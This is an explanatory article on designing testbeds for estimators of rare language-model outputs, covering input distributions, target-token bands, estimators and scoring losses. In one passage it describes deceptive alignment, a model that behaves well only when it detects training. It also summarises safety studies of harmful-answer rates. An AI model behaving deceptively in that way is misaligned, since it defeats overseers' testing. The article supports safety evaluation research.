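# Choosing target outputs and input distributions when testing estimators of rare language model outputs

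## How a rare-output testbed works

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. Some outputs are so rare that running the model on random inputs won't produce them in practice. Several methods now exist for estimating the probability of such outputs, a task called low probability estimation. To find out which methods work, researchers use testbeds, which are small artificial settings where they have already measured the true probabilities by brute force, using far more computation than the methods being tested are allowed.

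The problem of estimating rare outputs comes from AI safety. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton built the main testbed at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's short account of the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, gives two reasons to care about an output that never appeared in training. A deployed model may process many more inputs than it was trained on, so a very rare failure can still happen. The inputs can also change, by accident or because an attacker picks them, and a rare output may then become common.

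*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare safety failures in text generated by models of realistic scale, including large modern ones. Wu and Hilton's earlier testbed uses tiny models and single-token outputs. These outputs are very different from the failures people worry about, but the setup is small enough to check estimates against the true probabilities.

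### Why ordinary sampling fails

If a model produces an output on one random input in 100 million (a probability of 10^-8), a tester who runs it on 65,536 (2^16) random inputs should expect about 0.00066 hits. Only about one in 1,500 such tests would produce a hit. The tester would also almost always see no hits if the probability were 10^-9, and would always see none if the model could never produce the output. With no hits in n runs, the usual 95% confidence upper bound on the probability is about 3/n, which here is 4.6 × 10^-5, or about 4,600 times the true value. Even a test with one hit would give an estimate about 1,500 times too high.

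Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, states that we learn almost nothing from n random inputs about behaviours much rarer than 1/n. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the related point that an event of probability μ produces one hit per 1/μ runs on average. The event above would therefore need 100 million runs for one expected hit. An estimate good to within about 10% needs around 100 hits, or 10 billion runs.

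More efficient methods need fewer runs, but their estimates have to be checked. If such a method returns 3 × 10^-8, sampling with a similar amount of compute cannot show whether that is right. Theory can't settle it either. Importance sampling, which draws inputs from a changed distribution and corrects for the change, is in principle right on average, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that its estimates often collapse to zero for the rarest outputs. Other methods rely on assumptions about the model's internals that hold only approximately, and nobody can say in advance how much error this introduces. The methods therefore need to be tested on cases where the answer has already been measured by brute force. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the project, says this measurement takes a great deal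 of compute, but researchers can do it once because the setting is a toy.

### The task

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task with three ingredients: a model M, an input distribution D and a target token t. The input distribution is a formally specified rule for drawing random inputs. The target token is a single item of the model's vocabulary. The quantity to estimate is

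Pr over x ~ D of [M(x) = t],

the probability that t comes out on top when x is a random input from D. The model decodes at temperature 0, which means that it always outputs the token with the largest logit. Writing M_i(x) for the logit of token i, the event is that M_t(x) exceeds M_i(x) for every other token i.

The only randomness in this definition comes from sampling the input, since the model's output is fixed once the input is given. This probability therefore differs from the one a model assigns to a token when it predicts the next word. A token could get 5% of the prediction on every input and never be the top choice, and its probability here would then be exactly zero. The probability is also defined only for a given input distribution D. A token that is often the top choice after random fragments of Python code may almost never be the top choice after random Spanish words.

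The testbed uses single tokens as stand-ins for worse behaviours because the tokens' probabilities can be measured. Hilton's example of a target in the talk is the word "tree". In the general form of the problem, the event can be any yes-or-no property of the output that a computer can check, and in earlier theoretical work ARC imagined a "catastrophe detector" in that role. Wu and Hilton concede that anyone worried about one particular token could filter it out, and that the behaviours of real concern probably involve long stretches of generated text or actions in the world.

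### Models, reference samples and budget

The testbed has three transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two and four layers. These are very small models, since modern transformers can have over a hundred layers. Each has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and represents every position in the input as a vector of 512 numbers. They were trained on C4, a collection of web text, and CodeParrot, a collection of Python code.

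Wu and Hilton pair each model with eight input distributions, which range from strings of hexadecimal characters to lists of English words. All eight are product distributions, meaning that the token at each position is drawn independently of the others. With three models, this makes 24 combinations, or cells.

For each cell, they ran the model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and recorded the top token each time. A token's reference count, k, is the number of inputs on which it was the top token. Its reference probability is k divided by 2^32, which serves as an estimate of the true probability. Each input adds one to some token's count, so one set of runs covers the whole vocabulary. The 24 cells took about 103 billion runs in total.

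They then drew targets at random from the tokens whose reference probability lay between 10^-9 and 10^-5, the testbed's probability band. Most cells have 256 targets, but the hexadecimal distribution had only 159 eligible tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model, so the 24 cells have 5,926 targets in total.

Each method gets about 2^16 model calls, compared with about 2^32 for the reference run. At a true probability of 10^-8, the reference run should produce about 43 hits on average, and Parulekar and Liu put the resulting standard error at about 15% of the value. That is crude by the standards of most measurement, but precise enough to reveal estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten, which are common here.

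### The five estimators

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Suppose that under a changed input distribution the target appears once in a hundred draws, and each input that produces it is a million times more likely than under D. Each hit then gets a weight of 10^-6, and the estimate is 0.01 × 10^-6 = 10^-8. It is hard to find a distribution that makes the target common without concentrating on a few unusual inputs.

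Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) samples each input position independently, giving more weight to tokens that raise the target's logit more on average. It estimates this average effect with a linear approximation based on gradients. The method is suited to cases where many input tokens each raise the target's logit slightly and their effects roughly add up.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time and tending to stay where the target's logit is high. It can therefore detect targets that depend on a combination of tokens, such as one that the model outputs only when the last two input tokens are the same. ITGIS would tend to miss those targets. If either method finds no inputs that produce the target, its estimate is zero.

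The next two methods use activation extrapolation, which needs no such input. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's final activation, the vector from which it computes the logits, on random inputs. It splits each vector into a part along one direction that matters for the target and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic vectors that give the target the highest logit. QLD suits targets for which the part and the remainder vary almost independently and contribute about equally to the result.

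Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. It fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit over random inputs, then uses that distribution to estimate how often the target's logit will be the highest. GLD would do well on targets whose gap follows a normal distribution far into the tail, but in Wu and Hilton's tests it barely beat guessing the same constant for every target.

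Parulekar and Liu added a fifth method in 2026, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the model's final activations and starts with 2,000 activation vectors. At each stage it discards the 60% on which the target is furthest from having the highest score, copies the rest and moves the copies randomly within the region already reached. The estimate is the product of the survival rates. Each stage keeps 40% of the vectors, so an event with a probability of 10^-8 takes about 20 stages. The method suits targets that the model approaches gradually, provided the fitted distribution has the right amount of weight far from its centre. It uses 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations per target as QLD, even though both methods are allowed the same number of model calls.

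### Scoring the estimates

Probabilities that span four orders of magnitude need a score that looks at ratios. Under ordinary squared error, the targets near 10^-5 would decide everything, and a method could be wrong by a factor of a thousand at 10^-9 with no visible penalty. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss. For a reference probability p and an estimate q it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when the estimate is exact and grows as it gets worse. If p is 10^-8 and the estimate is 10^-9, ten times too low, then p/q is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. An estimate ten times too high, 10^-7, costs only 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that someone unsure of the answer scores best on average by giving their honest expected value.

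Log-space squared error is the squared difference between the logarithms of p and q. It gives the same penalty to an estimate ten times too high as to one ten times too low, but it is not a proper scoring rule.

Parulekar and Liu's shifted-power Bregman loss (SPB loss) is a family of proper scoring rules. In the same notation, it is the integral from p to q of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt. They multiply this by p^(α − 2 − γ) before averaging over targets. The small shift ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much more an underestimate is penalized than an equally large overestimate. The two are penalized nearly equally at α = 1.5, and setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. A positive γ gives extra weight to the rarest targets.

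The scores for a target with a reference probability of 10^-8 compare as follows. The second row uses base-ten logarithms. The SPB row uses α = 1.5, γ = 0 and a shift of 3.5 × 10^-12, which Parulekar and Liu chose for that setting.

| Score | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itakura–Saito loss | 6.70 | 1.40 | infinite |
| Log-space squared error | 1 | 1 | infinite |
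| SPB loss | 2.95 | 2.96 | about 103 |

The last column is a practical problem because ITGIS and MHIS do return zeros, and a single zero would ruin a method's average. Wu and Hilton therefore apply an affine fit before scoring, replacing each estimate q with aq^c + b. On a logarithmic scale, a shifts all of a method's estimates up or down together and c stretches or squeezes their spread, while b sets a floor that lifts the zeros. They choose the three numbers separately for each method and input distribution to minimise the Itakura–Saito loss. When scoring a target, they fit these numbers using only the other targets' reference probabilities, so that the target's own reference probability doesn't influence the fit.

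The fit also corrects errors unrelated to zeros. If a method's estimates are all ten times too high, setting a to 0.1 corrects them. Parulekar and Liu object that in real use nobody would have the reference probabilities this correction needs, so they score the raw estimates instead.

The builder of a rare-output testbed has to choose which input distributions to use. This choice affects which methods can be tested, because ITGIS is defined only for product distributions, while QLD and GLD would run unchanged on any others. The builder also needs rules for how rare the target tokens may be and which of the eligible tokens to use. Results can be averaged over all targets or grouped by difficulty. Grouping requires a measure of difficulty, and rarity alone may not be enough, since two equally rare tokens can differ greatly in difficulty for a given method. How far a ranking of methods can be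 trusted beyond the tested cases depends on the number of models, distributions and targets. Wu and Hilton's 5,926 targets cover a narrower range of cases than their number suggests, because they come from three small models with the same training data and eight input distributions.

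## Choosing the input distributions

Wu and Hilton built each of their eight input distributions from a list of allowed tokens with a weight for each token. Most weights are based on how often the tokens occur in English, Spanish or Python text, so common tokens appear often in the inputs, but in random order. Some distributions also fix the tokens at certain positions.

| Name | Allowed tokens | Source of the weights | Fixed parts | Length in tokens |
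|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hex* | Hexadecimal characters only | Long random hexadecimal strings | None | 33 |
| *camel* | A capital letter, then only lowercase letters | Python code | None | 33 |
| *colon* | Any token found in Python code | Python code | A colon at the end | 34 |
| *if* | Any token found in Python code | Python code | The word "if" at the start | 34 |
| *caps* | Capital letters or punctuation | English text | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and a quotation mark at the start | 21 |
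| *english* | Letters after a space, or punctuation | English text | None | 26 |
| *spanish* | Letters and spaces | Spanish text | None | 25 |
| *icl* | Tokens that start with a given letter | English text | A repeated pattern, "A for … R for …" | 29 |

An *english* input is a start-of-text marker followed by 25 random tokens. Part of one reads "is invent School not found from cm an in one to shooting everyone". A *hex* input looks like "aa5acbf6aad468813f94c2fbbff4dc65eadc1553", and most of its tokens are single characters.

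The *icl* distribution has the most fixed text. Its name stands for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Each input spells ARCTHEORY with a random word for each letter, as in "A for American R for Return C for crack". It then adds one more letter, with all letters equally likely, and stops after "for", so the model must supply the next word. The sample quoted above ends "Y for your V for". Only the nine words and the last letter are random, which makes 10 of the 29 tokens.

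### Why every position is independent

Because all eight are product distributions, the probability of an input x with k tokens is

p(x) = p_1(x_1) × p_2(x_2) × … × p_k(x_k),

where p_i is the list of token probabilities for position i. Fixed positions fit this form, since their lists give one token a probability of 1.

ITGIS works only when the input distribution p draws each token independently. The method builds its changed distribution q one position at a time, starting from p_i, the list of token probabilities at position i. If a token's probability depended on its neighbors, there would be no single list to start from. ITGIS multiplies p_i(x_i) by exp(s_i(x_i)/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here s_i(x_i) estimates how much token x_i at position i raises the target's logit on average, and the temperature T sets how strongly the method favors such tokens. An input that produces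 the target then gets the weight p(x)/q(x), which is the product of p_i(x_i)/q_i(x_i) over all positions.

Independence between tokens makes MHIS faster to run, but the method doesn't require it. At each step of its random walk, MHIS draws a new token for one position with probability proportional to p_i(x_i) × exp(g/T), where g is a gradient-based estimate of how much the new token would raise the target's logit. In a product distribution, the list p_i stays the same whatever the other tokens are, so proposals take little compute. If the tokens depended on each other, the method would have to recompute the list for the whole vocabulary at every step. Alternatively, it could propose tokens without using p_i and correct for this afterwards, since the random walk needs only the ratio of the new input's probability to the old one's. A text-generating model can compute that ratio, but this takes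 an extra run for each proposal.

The methods that work on activations need only random inputs. Parulekar and Liu count this as an advantage of GA-AMLS, because importance sampling requires the exact probability of every input sequence. A testbed of product distributions provides those probabilities, but a company with a log of user prompts wouldn't have them. The testbed therefore gives importance sampling information that it may lack in practice.

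Testing a method can also be pointless when the input tokens are independent. Wu and Hilton mention an existing algorithm that steers text generation by repeatedly filling in missing tokens. It has no advantage over ordinary sampling when all tokens except the last are independent.

### What independence leaves out

In real prompts, tokens depend heavily on each other. A question has grammar and a topic, and "New" makes "York" more likely. The *english* inputs have the word frequencies of English but none of this structure, so results on them give little evidence about failures that only a coherent request would trigger.

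Wu and Hilton name this as one of the two main limitations of their setup. They propose using the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution and adapting some of the estimators to it. The reference measurement would then take more compute, because the generative model would have to produce 4.3 billion prompts for every cell, whereas a product distribution needs only draws from fixed lists.

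The remedy matters for one of the uses they have in mind, testing for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only when it is. They suggest an input distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model might receive in deployment. The tester would then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs from this distribution.

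A product distribution that drew 25 tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary could produce any 25-token prompt, but each would have a probability of about 10^-117. A generator that gave each successive token of a realistic prompt a 10% chance would give that prompt a probability of 10^-25. Failures that depend on realistic prompts would be much less rare under the generator, so an estimator would be more likely to detect them.

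### Which targets a distribution makes available

The input distribution also determines which tokens can be targets, which is why *hex* fell short of 256 targets on the two larger models. Wu and Hilton don't explain the shortage, but a likely reason is that *hex* inputs all look very similar, so the models rarely output anything unusual.

Changing the distribution therefore changes the targets as well as the inputs. If a method does better on *icl* than on *spanish*, the cause may be the inputs, the tokens that are rare under each distribution, or both.

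The same loss can also be a better result on one input distribution than on another. Wu and Hilton include a baseline that gives every target the same estimate, the constant that minimizes the loss. Its Itakura–Saito loss is 1.91 for *english* on the one-layer model and 2.99 for *colon* on the two-layer model, so a loss of 1.5 is a much better result on *colon*. The baseline ignores the model and the inputs, so the difference between its two losses comes only from how the targets' reference probabilities are spread.

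### How the winner changes with the distribution

These are the losses on the four-layer model, after the affine fit. Lower is better.

| Distribution | Constant | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hex* | 2.48 | 2.43 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| *camel* | 2.49 | 2.45 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| *colon* | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.13 | 1.17 |
| *if* | 2.65 | 1.83 | 1.84 | 0.93 |
| *caps* | 2.60 | 2.41 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
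| *english* | 2.70 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| *spanish* | 2.64 | 1.77 | 1.66 | 2.19 |
| *icl* | 2.50 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 0.55 |

MHIS has a much lower loss than ITGIS on *icl* (0.55 against 2.30) but a higher one on *spanish* (2.19 against 1.66). On a testbed with only *icl* and *colon*, MHIS would have come first by a wide margin, with an average loss of 0.86 against 2.21 for ITGIS. With only *english* and *spanish*, ITGIS would have come first at 1.33, QLD second at 1.67, and MHIS last at 1.75.

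Across the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, MHIS has the lowest loss in 12, ITGIS in 11 and QLD in one. The one for QLD is the one-layer model on *spanish*, where its loss is 1.56 against 1.64 for ITGIS, but QLD no longer ranks first there under log-space squared error. Importance sampling generally outperforms activation extrapolation, but QLD has a lower loss than MHIS on *spanish* for all three models.

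Only three distributions have the same winner on all three models. MHIS wins on *hex* and *colon*, and ITGIS wins on *camel*. On *icl*, ITGIS wins on the one-layer model (0.80 against 1.23), while MHIS wins on the two-layer model (1.05 against 1.64) and the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton believe MHIS does better on larger models because they are harder to approximate as linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens.

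This could happen in the *icl* pattern through copying. If the prompt contains "H for house" and ends with "H for", a model that has picked up the pattern may repeat "house". A rare word starting with H could then become the output if it appears in the H slot and the last letter is also H. The last letter is usually something else, so the word in the H slot has little effect on average. ITGIS would therefore tend to miss this combination, while MHIS could find it. This is a conjecture, but it fits the weak result for MHIS with one layer, since copying of this kind generally takes at least two layers.

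The tuned temperatures support the same conclusion. Wu and Hilton tuned T separately for each importance sampling method in each cell, trying nine values from 0.2 to 5. For ITGIS on the four-layer model, the best value was 3.34 on *icl* and 5, the maximum, on *hex*. It was 1.5 or lower in every other cell. A high temperature leaves the input distribution almost unchanged, so ITGIS did best in these two cells by staying close to ordinary sampling, and its losses there were barely better than the constant's.

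The distribution matters for activation-based methods too. QLD clearly beats the constant on *english*, *spanish* and *if*, but hardly at all on *hex* or *icl*. Wu reports that he and his colleagues also tried estimators that track the mean and covariance of the activations from layer to layer. These performed poorly because the activations were far from normally distributed, especially when the input distribution allowed few possibilities. They might have done better on a testbed with more varied inputs.

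### Four distributions for development and four for testing

Wu and Hilton developed their methods on *hex*, *camel*, *colon* and *if*. They finalized the methods before running them on *caps*, *english*, *spanish* and *icl*.

The split guards against overfitting to the testbed. A researcher who makes the many choices involved in developing an estimator by looking at scores may end up with a method that suits only the distributions in use. For example, several directions for splitting the activations were tried before one was chosen for QLD. If that choice had worked only because of a quirk of Python tokens, QLD should have scored worse on the other four distributions.

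They didn't get worse. The table gives the average losses over the three models for each half.

| Distributions | Constant | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 2.63 | 2.06 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| Held-out | 2.51 | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.53 |

Every method did slightly better on the held-out half, although the constant's lower loss there suggests that those targets were a little easier. The split was a stricter test than a random one would have been, because the development half consists of hexadecimal strings and Python tokens, while the held-out half uses English and Spanish.

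The two importance sampling methods, MHIS and ITGIS, beat QLD on both halves, consistent with Wu and Hilton's description of the results as qualitatively the same, but the order of the two methods changes. MHIS is well ahead of ITGIS on the development half and slightly behind on the held-out half. The reversal is clearer on the two-layer model, where MHIS leads by 1.68 to 1.98 on the development half and ITGIS leads by 1.41 to 1.63 on the held-out half.

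The researchers still tuned the temperatures and the affine fits on each held-out distribution, so these distributions were only partly held out. They tuned the temperatures using 100 other tokens with reference probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3. A tester could do the same in practice, since about 10 million ordinary samples would measure such probabilities well enough. Parulekar and Liu object to the affine fit because it can't be justified this way. The split also can't reveal overfitting to features that all eight distributions share, such as independent tokens and short inputs.

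### Studies that put the randomness elsewhere

Other studies keep the prompt fixed and let the output vary. They run the model at temperature 1, where it picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. The tokens no longer need to be independent, because the model gives the exact probability of each token given the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of a whole answer, which importance sampling needs. These studies estimate how often one prompt leads to a failure over repeated runs, rather than what share of prompts lead to one.

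In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took their prompts from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. They used 313 requests without jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each of five safety-trained models. A separate judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of at least 0.75 as the target event.

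When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing its top token, 1.6% of requests led to a harmful answer. When 10,000 answers were sampled per request, 74.0% of requests led to at least one harmful answer. With 10,000 samples as the reference, the smallest nonzero probability it can record for a request is 10^-4. The judge's errors also limit the reference, since one false alarm in 10,000 harmless answers would look like a real failure rate of 10^-4.

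The choice of inputs still matters when the prompts are fixed. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording may therefore be badly wrong for another.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a single prompt for their main results: "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc". It opens a story from the validation data of TinyStories, a family of small models that write simple children's stories. They sampled 100-token continuations and defined events as extreme values of two scores, the log-probability of the continuation and a readability index that rises with characters per word and words per sentence. A high readability index is a kind of failure for a model meant to write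 for children.

A formula like this is easy to compute, but nonsense can satisfy it. One high-scoring text is mostly the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. To get reference probabilities, Dorman and colleagues sampled 4.2 million continuations, so one hit corresponds to a probability of about 2.4 × 10^-7. The error can be kept to about 10% only for probabilities of about 2.4 × 10^-5 or higher. They also estimated much smaller probabilities. For those, they could compute confidence intervals and check whether longer runs changed the result, but they had no independent measurement.

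*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* chooses events that make a much more precise reference possible. It covers 319 events in outputs of 10 to 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most of these events occur when a particular token appears anywhere in the output. In each run, the researchers added up the probabilities that the model gave the token at every step until its first appearance. The average of these sums over many runs equals the probability of the event, and even runs in which the token never appears contribute to it.

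With 1,024,000 runs, this method estimated a probability of 1.08 × 10^-9 with a standard error of about 1.3%. Counting hits would take around 10^11 runs to get within 10%. The same shortcut isn't available in Wu and Hilton's setting, where the output is deterministic, so each input either produces the target or doesn't.

The reference probabilities were less precise for more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in a given order, the rarest event had an estimated probability of 1.25 × 10^-6, with a standard error of about 7%. For events defined by a classifier that scores text for profanity, the researchers had to count hits, and the standard error was already about 18% at a probability of 6.25 × 10^-5.

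In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) varied both the prompts and the outputs. They chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only for helpfulness generated 100,000 queries about how to make it. This is close to the remedy Wu and Hilton proposed, since a generative model supplies natural prompts whose tokens depend on each other.

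Each query then has its own probability of producing the harmful behavior. Jones and colleagues measured this as the probability of one specific harmful answer, the probability of an important keyword within that answer, or the share of sampled answers that contained the keyword. Most of their experiments use the first two, because they can be computed exactly from the model's token probabilities, even when they are extremely small. But both may miss other harmful answers, and the keyword measure assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

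The aim was to forecast the highest such probability in a large set of queries from a small one. Forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries were checked against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 others, and were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. The number of queries limits this check to behaviors that at least about one query in 90,000 brings out, a probability of roughly 10^-5 over the input distribution. Wu and Hilton's most common targets have about this probability, and their rarest are about 10,000 times less likely.

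## Choosing target tokens inside a probability band

In each of the 24 cells, Wu and Hilton draw 256 targets at random from the tokens whose reference probability lies between 10^-9 and 10^-5, or take them all if there are fewer. In counts out of 2^32, the band runs from 5 to 42,949, since the lower limit is 4.29 and counts are whole numbers. The selection doesn't depend on what a token means or how well any method does on it. Parulekar and Liu follow the same procedure.

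The band fits the budget of 2^16 model calls per method. Wu explains that ordinary sampling with this budget should almost never give a nonzero estimate in the band, while QLD should still get some signal throughout it. The papers don't quantify how well this holds, so most of the numbers below are new calculations from the published sample sizes, budgets, losses and target counts.

### The upper edge and ordinary sampling

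If a token is the model's top output with probability p on a random input, the chance that this happens at least once in 65,536 random inputs is about 1 − exp(−65,536p). At the upper edge of the band, where p is 10^-5, that chance is 48%, which is too high to call "almost never". A single hit there would give an estimate of 1/65,536, or about 1.5 × 10^-5, which is only 1.5 times the true value.

The chance falls quickly below the edge. The table assumes that target probabilities are log-uniform, meaning that each factor of ten in probability contains the same number of targets.

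| True probability | Average chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 22% |
| 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 2.5% |
| 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 0.26% |
| 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 0.03% |

The average over the whole band is about 6%. The actual targets are skewed towards the rare end, which lowers the average to about 5%, or somewhat under 300 of the 5,926 targets. Ordinary sampling therefore fails on the testbed as a whole, but not on targets within a factor of ten of the band's highest probability.

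Keeping the chance of a hit below 5% for every target would require lowering the band's upper edge to about 8 × 10^-7. This would remove roughly a fifth of the targets and leave a band spanning less than three orders of magnitude.

The upper edge also keeps the targets apart from the more common tokens, between 10^-5 and 10^-3, on which Wu and Hilton tuned their temperatures. Parulekar and Liu used 100 tokens from that same range to choose the heavy-tailed distribution and the type of random move in GA-AMLS. Since the two ranges don't overlap, these choices didn't depend on the tokens that later served as targets. By contrast, Wu explains that the researchers fitted the four parameters in GLD's formula to the targets themselves.

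### The lower edge

QLD's estimate is a fraction of its 2^32 synthetic vectors, so its smallest possible nonzero value is 1/2^32, or about 2.3 × 10^-10. If the method's assumptions held exactly, a target token with probability 10^-9 would appear in 4.29 of these vectors on average. The expected count in the reference run is the same because that run also has 2^32 samples.

Those 4.29 synthetic hits carry less information than 4.29 real ones, since each part and each remainder appears in 65,536 combinations. If the part along the chosen direction alone determined whether a sample was a hit, one unusual part would produce a hit with every remainder, and QLD would do no better than ordinary sampling. Wu therefore wanted a direction that splits the contribution to the output roughly equally between the part and the remainder.

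The two edges of the band can't be set independently, because both depend on the number of model calls. With n calls, ordinary sampling starts to produce hits at probabilities around 1/n, and QLD's smallest nonzero estimate is 1/n². For 65,536 calls these limits are 1.5 × 10^-5 and 2.3 × 10^-10, and the band sits just inside them. If a builder cut the budget to about 5,100 calls, ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of a hit at 10^-5. But QLD would then have only 26 million synthetic vectors, so its smallest nonzero estimate would be about 4 × 10^-8, and the bottom 1.6 orders of magnitude of the band would fall below that.

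That limit applies only to the ordinary version of QLD. Wu notes that splitting each activation into k parts instead of two would give n^k synthetic vectors. Three parts would give about 2.8 × 10^14, enough in principle for probabilities far below 10^-9. However, the sorting trick that makes QLD fast works only because one of its two parts lies along a single direction. Wu also tried replacing one of the parts with a normal distribution, which gives a nonzero estimate even when no synthetic vector produces the target token, but this did worse than ordinary QLD. GA-AMLS has no such limit because its estimate is a product of survival rates, and it can keep adding factors to that product.

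For these methods, the reference run limits how low the band can go. Parulekar and Liu put the relative standard error of the reference at about 48% for a probability of 10^-9. At 10^-10, the expected count would be 0.43, and about two thirds of such tokens would never appear in the reference run.

### Selecting on a noisy count

The testbed selects tokens by their measured probability, since the true one is unknown. Near the upper edge this makes no practical difference, because a count of 42,949 has a standard error of about 0.5%. Near the lower edge it matters a good deal. Parulekar and Liu treat the reference count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for the number of times a rare event happens in many independent trials. A token is eligible if its count is at least 5, so the model gives these chances:

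| True probability | Expected count | Chance of being eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^-10 | 0.86 | 0.2% |
| 5 × 10^-10 | 2.15 | 7% |
| 10^-9 | 4.29 | 43% |
| 2 × 10^-9 | 8.59 | 93% |
| 3 × 10^-9 | 12.9 | 99.6% |

The lower edge is therefore gradual, and the number of tokens that get in from below depends on how many lie below it. If tokens are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale around the edge, about 150 of the 5,926 targets have true probabilities under 10^-9. The number would be higher if tokens become more numerous as they get rarer.

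Tokens included this way happened to come up more often than expected, so their reference probabilities are too high. A token with a true probability of 10^-9 that passes the test has an average count of 6.2, which makes its reference probability about 1.45 × 10^-9 on average. For a token with a true probability of 5 × 10^-10, the average count after passing is 5.5, and the reference probability is about two and a half times the true one. An estimator that gave the exact true probability would seem to underestimate both tokens, and the Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates most heavily.

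Using one reference run to select targets and a separate run to score them would remove this bias. Some selected tokens would then have a count of zero in the second run, and the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the reference is zero. But the infinite term, −ln p, is the same for every method, so dropping it doesn't change their ranking. The remaining loss is p/q + ln q, up to a constant, and works with a reference of zero. This approach requires either a second set of 103 billion model runs or half as many samples for each purpose.

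### How much of the loss is reference noise

Even without the selection effect, a perfect estimator would not score zero, because the reference it is compared with is slightly wrong. Let p be the true probability, q the estimate and k the expected reference count. The measured probability is right on average, but its logarithm is too low by about 1/(2k) on average. The expected Itakura–Saito loss is therefore about

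p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 + 1/(2k).

Only the last term remains for a perfect estimator. It is 0.1 at a count of 5, 0.01 at 50 and 0.001 at 500, and it averages about 0.015 over the mix of counts among the real targets. Wu and Hilton's three main methods have average losses of roughly 1 to 2, so reference noise makes up around 1% of their loss. Even the lowest loss on the four-layer model, 0.55 for MHIS on *icl*, is far above a perfect estimator's loss.

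The extra term doesn't contain q, so to this approximation it is the same for every method, but the scatter around the average depends on the method. If an estimate is ten times too low, p/q is 10, and a 48% error in the reference moves the loss up or down by about 4.8. If the estimate is ten times too high, the same error moves p/q by only about 0.05. Much of the noise in a comparison therefore comes from very rare targets that one of the methods badly underestimates.

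Parulekar and Liu compare the noise in the reference values with the estimators' errors on a logarithmic scale. For counts between 5 and 19, the standard deviation of the reference's base-ten logarithm is at most about 0.19. The errors of QLD and GA-AMLS have standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.1 across tokens. They conclude that noise can't explain the differences between the estimators' behavior, but that it matters for totals dominated by the rarest targets. A positive γ in the SPB loss increases the effect of this noise because it gives the most weight to the targets with the noisiest references.

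As a check, they repeated their main comparisons using only targets with counts of at least 20, and then at least 50, which limits the relative standard error to about 22% and 14%. The two filters remove 1,310 and 2,028 of the 5,926 targets. They also raise the band's lower edge to 4.7 × 10^-9 and 1.2 × 10^-8, and narrowing the band lowers the losses by itself.

### How the width of the band sets the constant's score

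The constant baseline shows how strong this effect is. If every target gets the same estimate c, the average Itakura–Saito loss is

mean(p)/c − mean(ln p) + ln c − 1.

This is smallest when c equals the mean of the targets' probabilities, and the loss is then

ln(mean(p)) − mean(ln p).

The result is zero when all targets are equally rare and grows as they spread out. For log-uniform targets in a band whose upper edge is R times its lower edge, it becomes

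ln((R − 1) / (√R × ln R)).

Under squared error in log space, the best constant estimate is the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Its loss is the variance of ln p, which is (ln R)²/12.

| Width of band | Itakura–Saito loss of best constant | Log-space squared error of best constant |
|---|---|---|
| Four factors of ten | 2.38 | 7.07 |
| Two factors of ten | 0.77 | 1.77 |
| One factor of ten | 0.21 | 0.44 |

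An Itakura–Saito loss of 0.9 would be among the best on Wu and Hilton's testbed, but worse than the loss of a constant estimate on a testbed whose band spans only two factors of ten. A band of one factor of ten would also leave only a small gap between the loss due to noise and the constant's loss. If that band ran from 10^-9 to 10^-8, even a perfect estimator would have about a fifth of the constant's loss.

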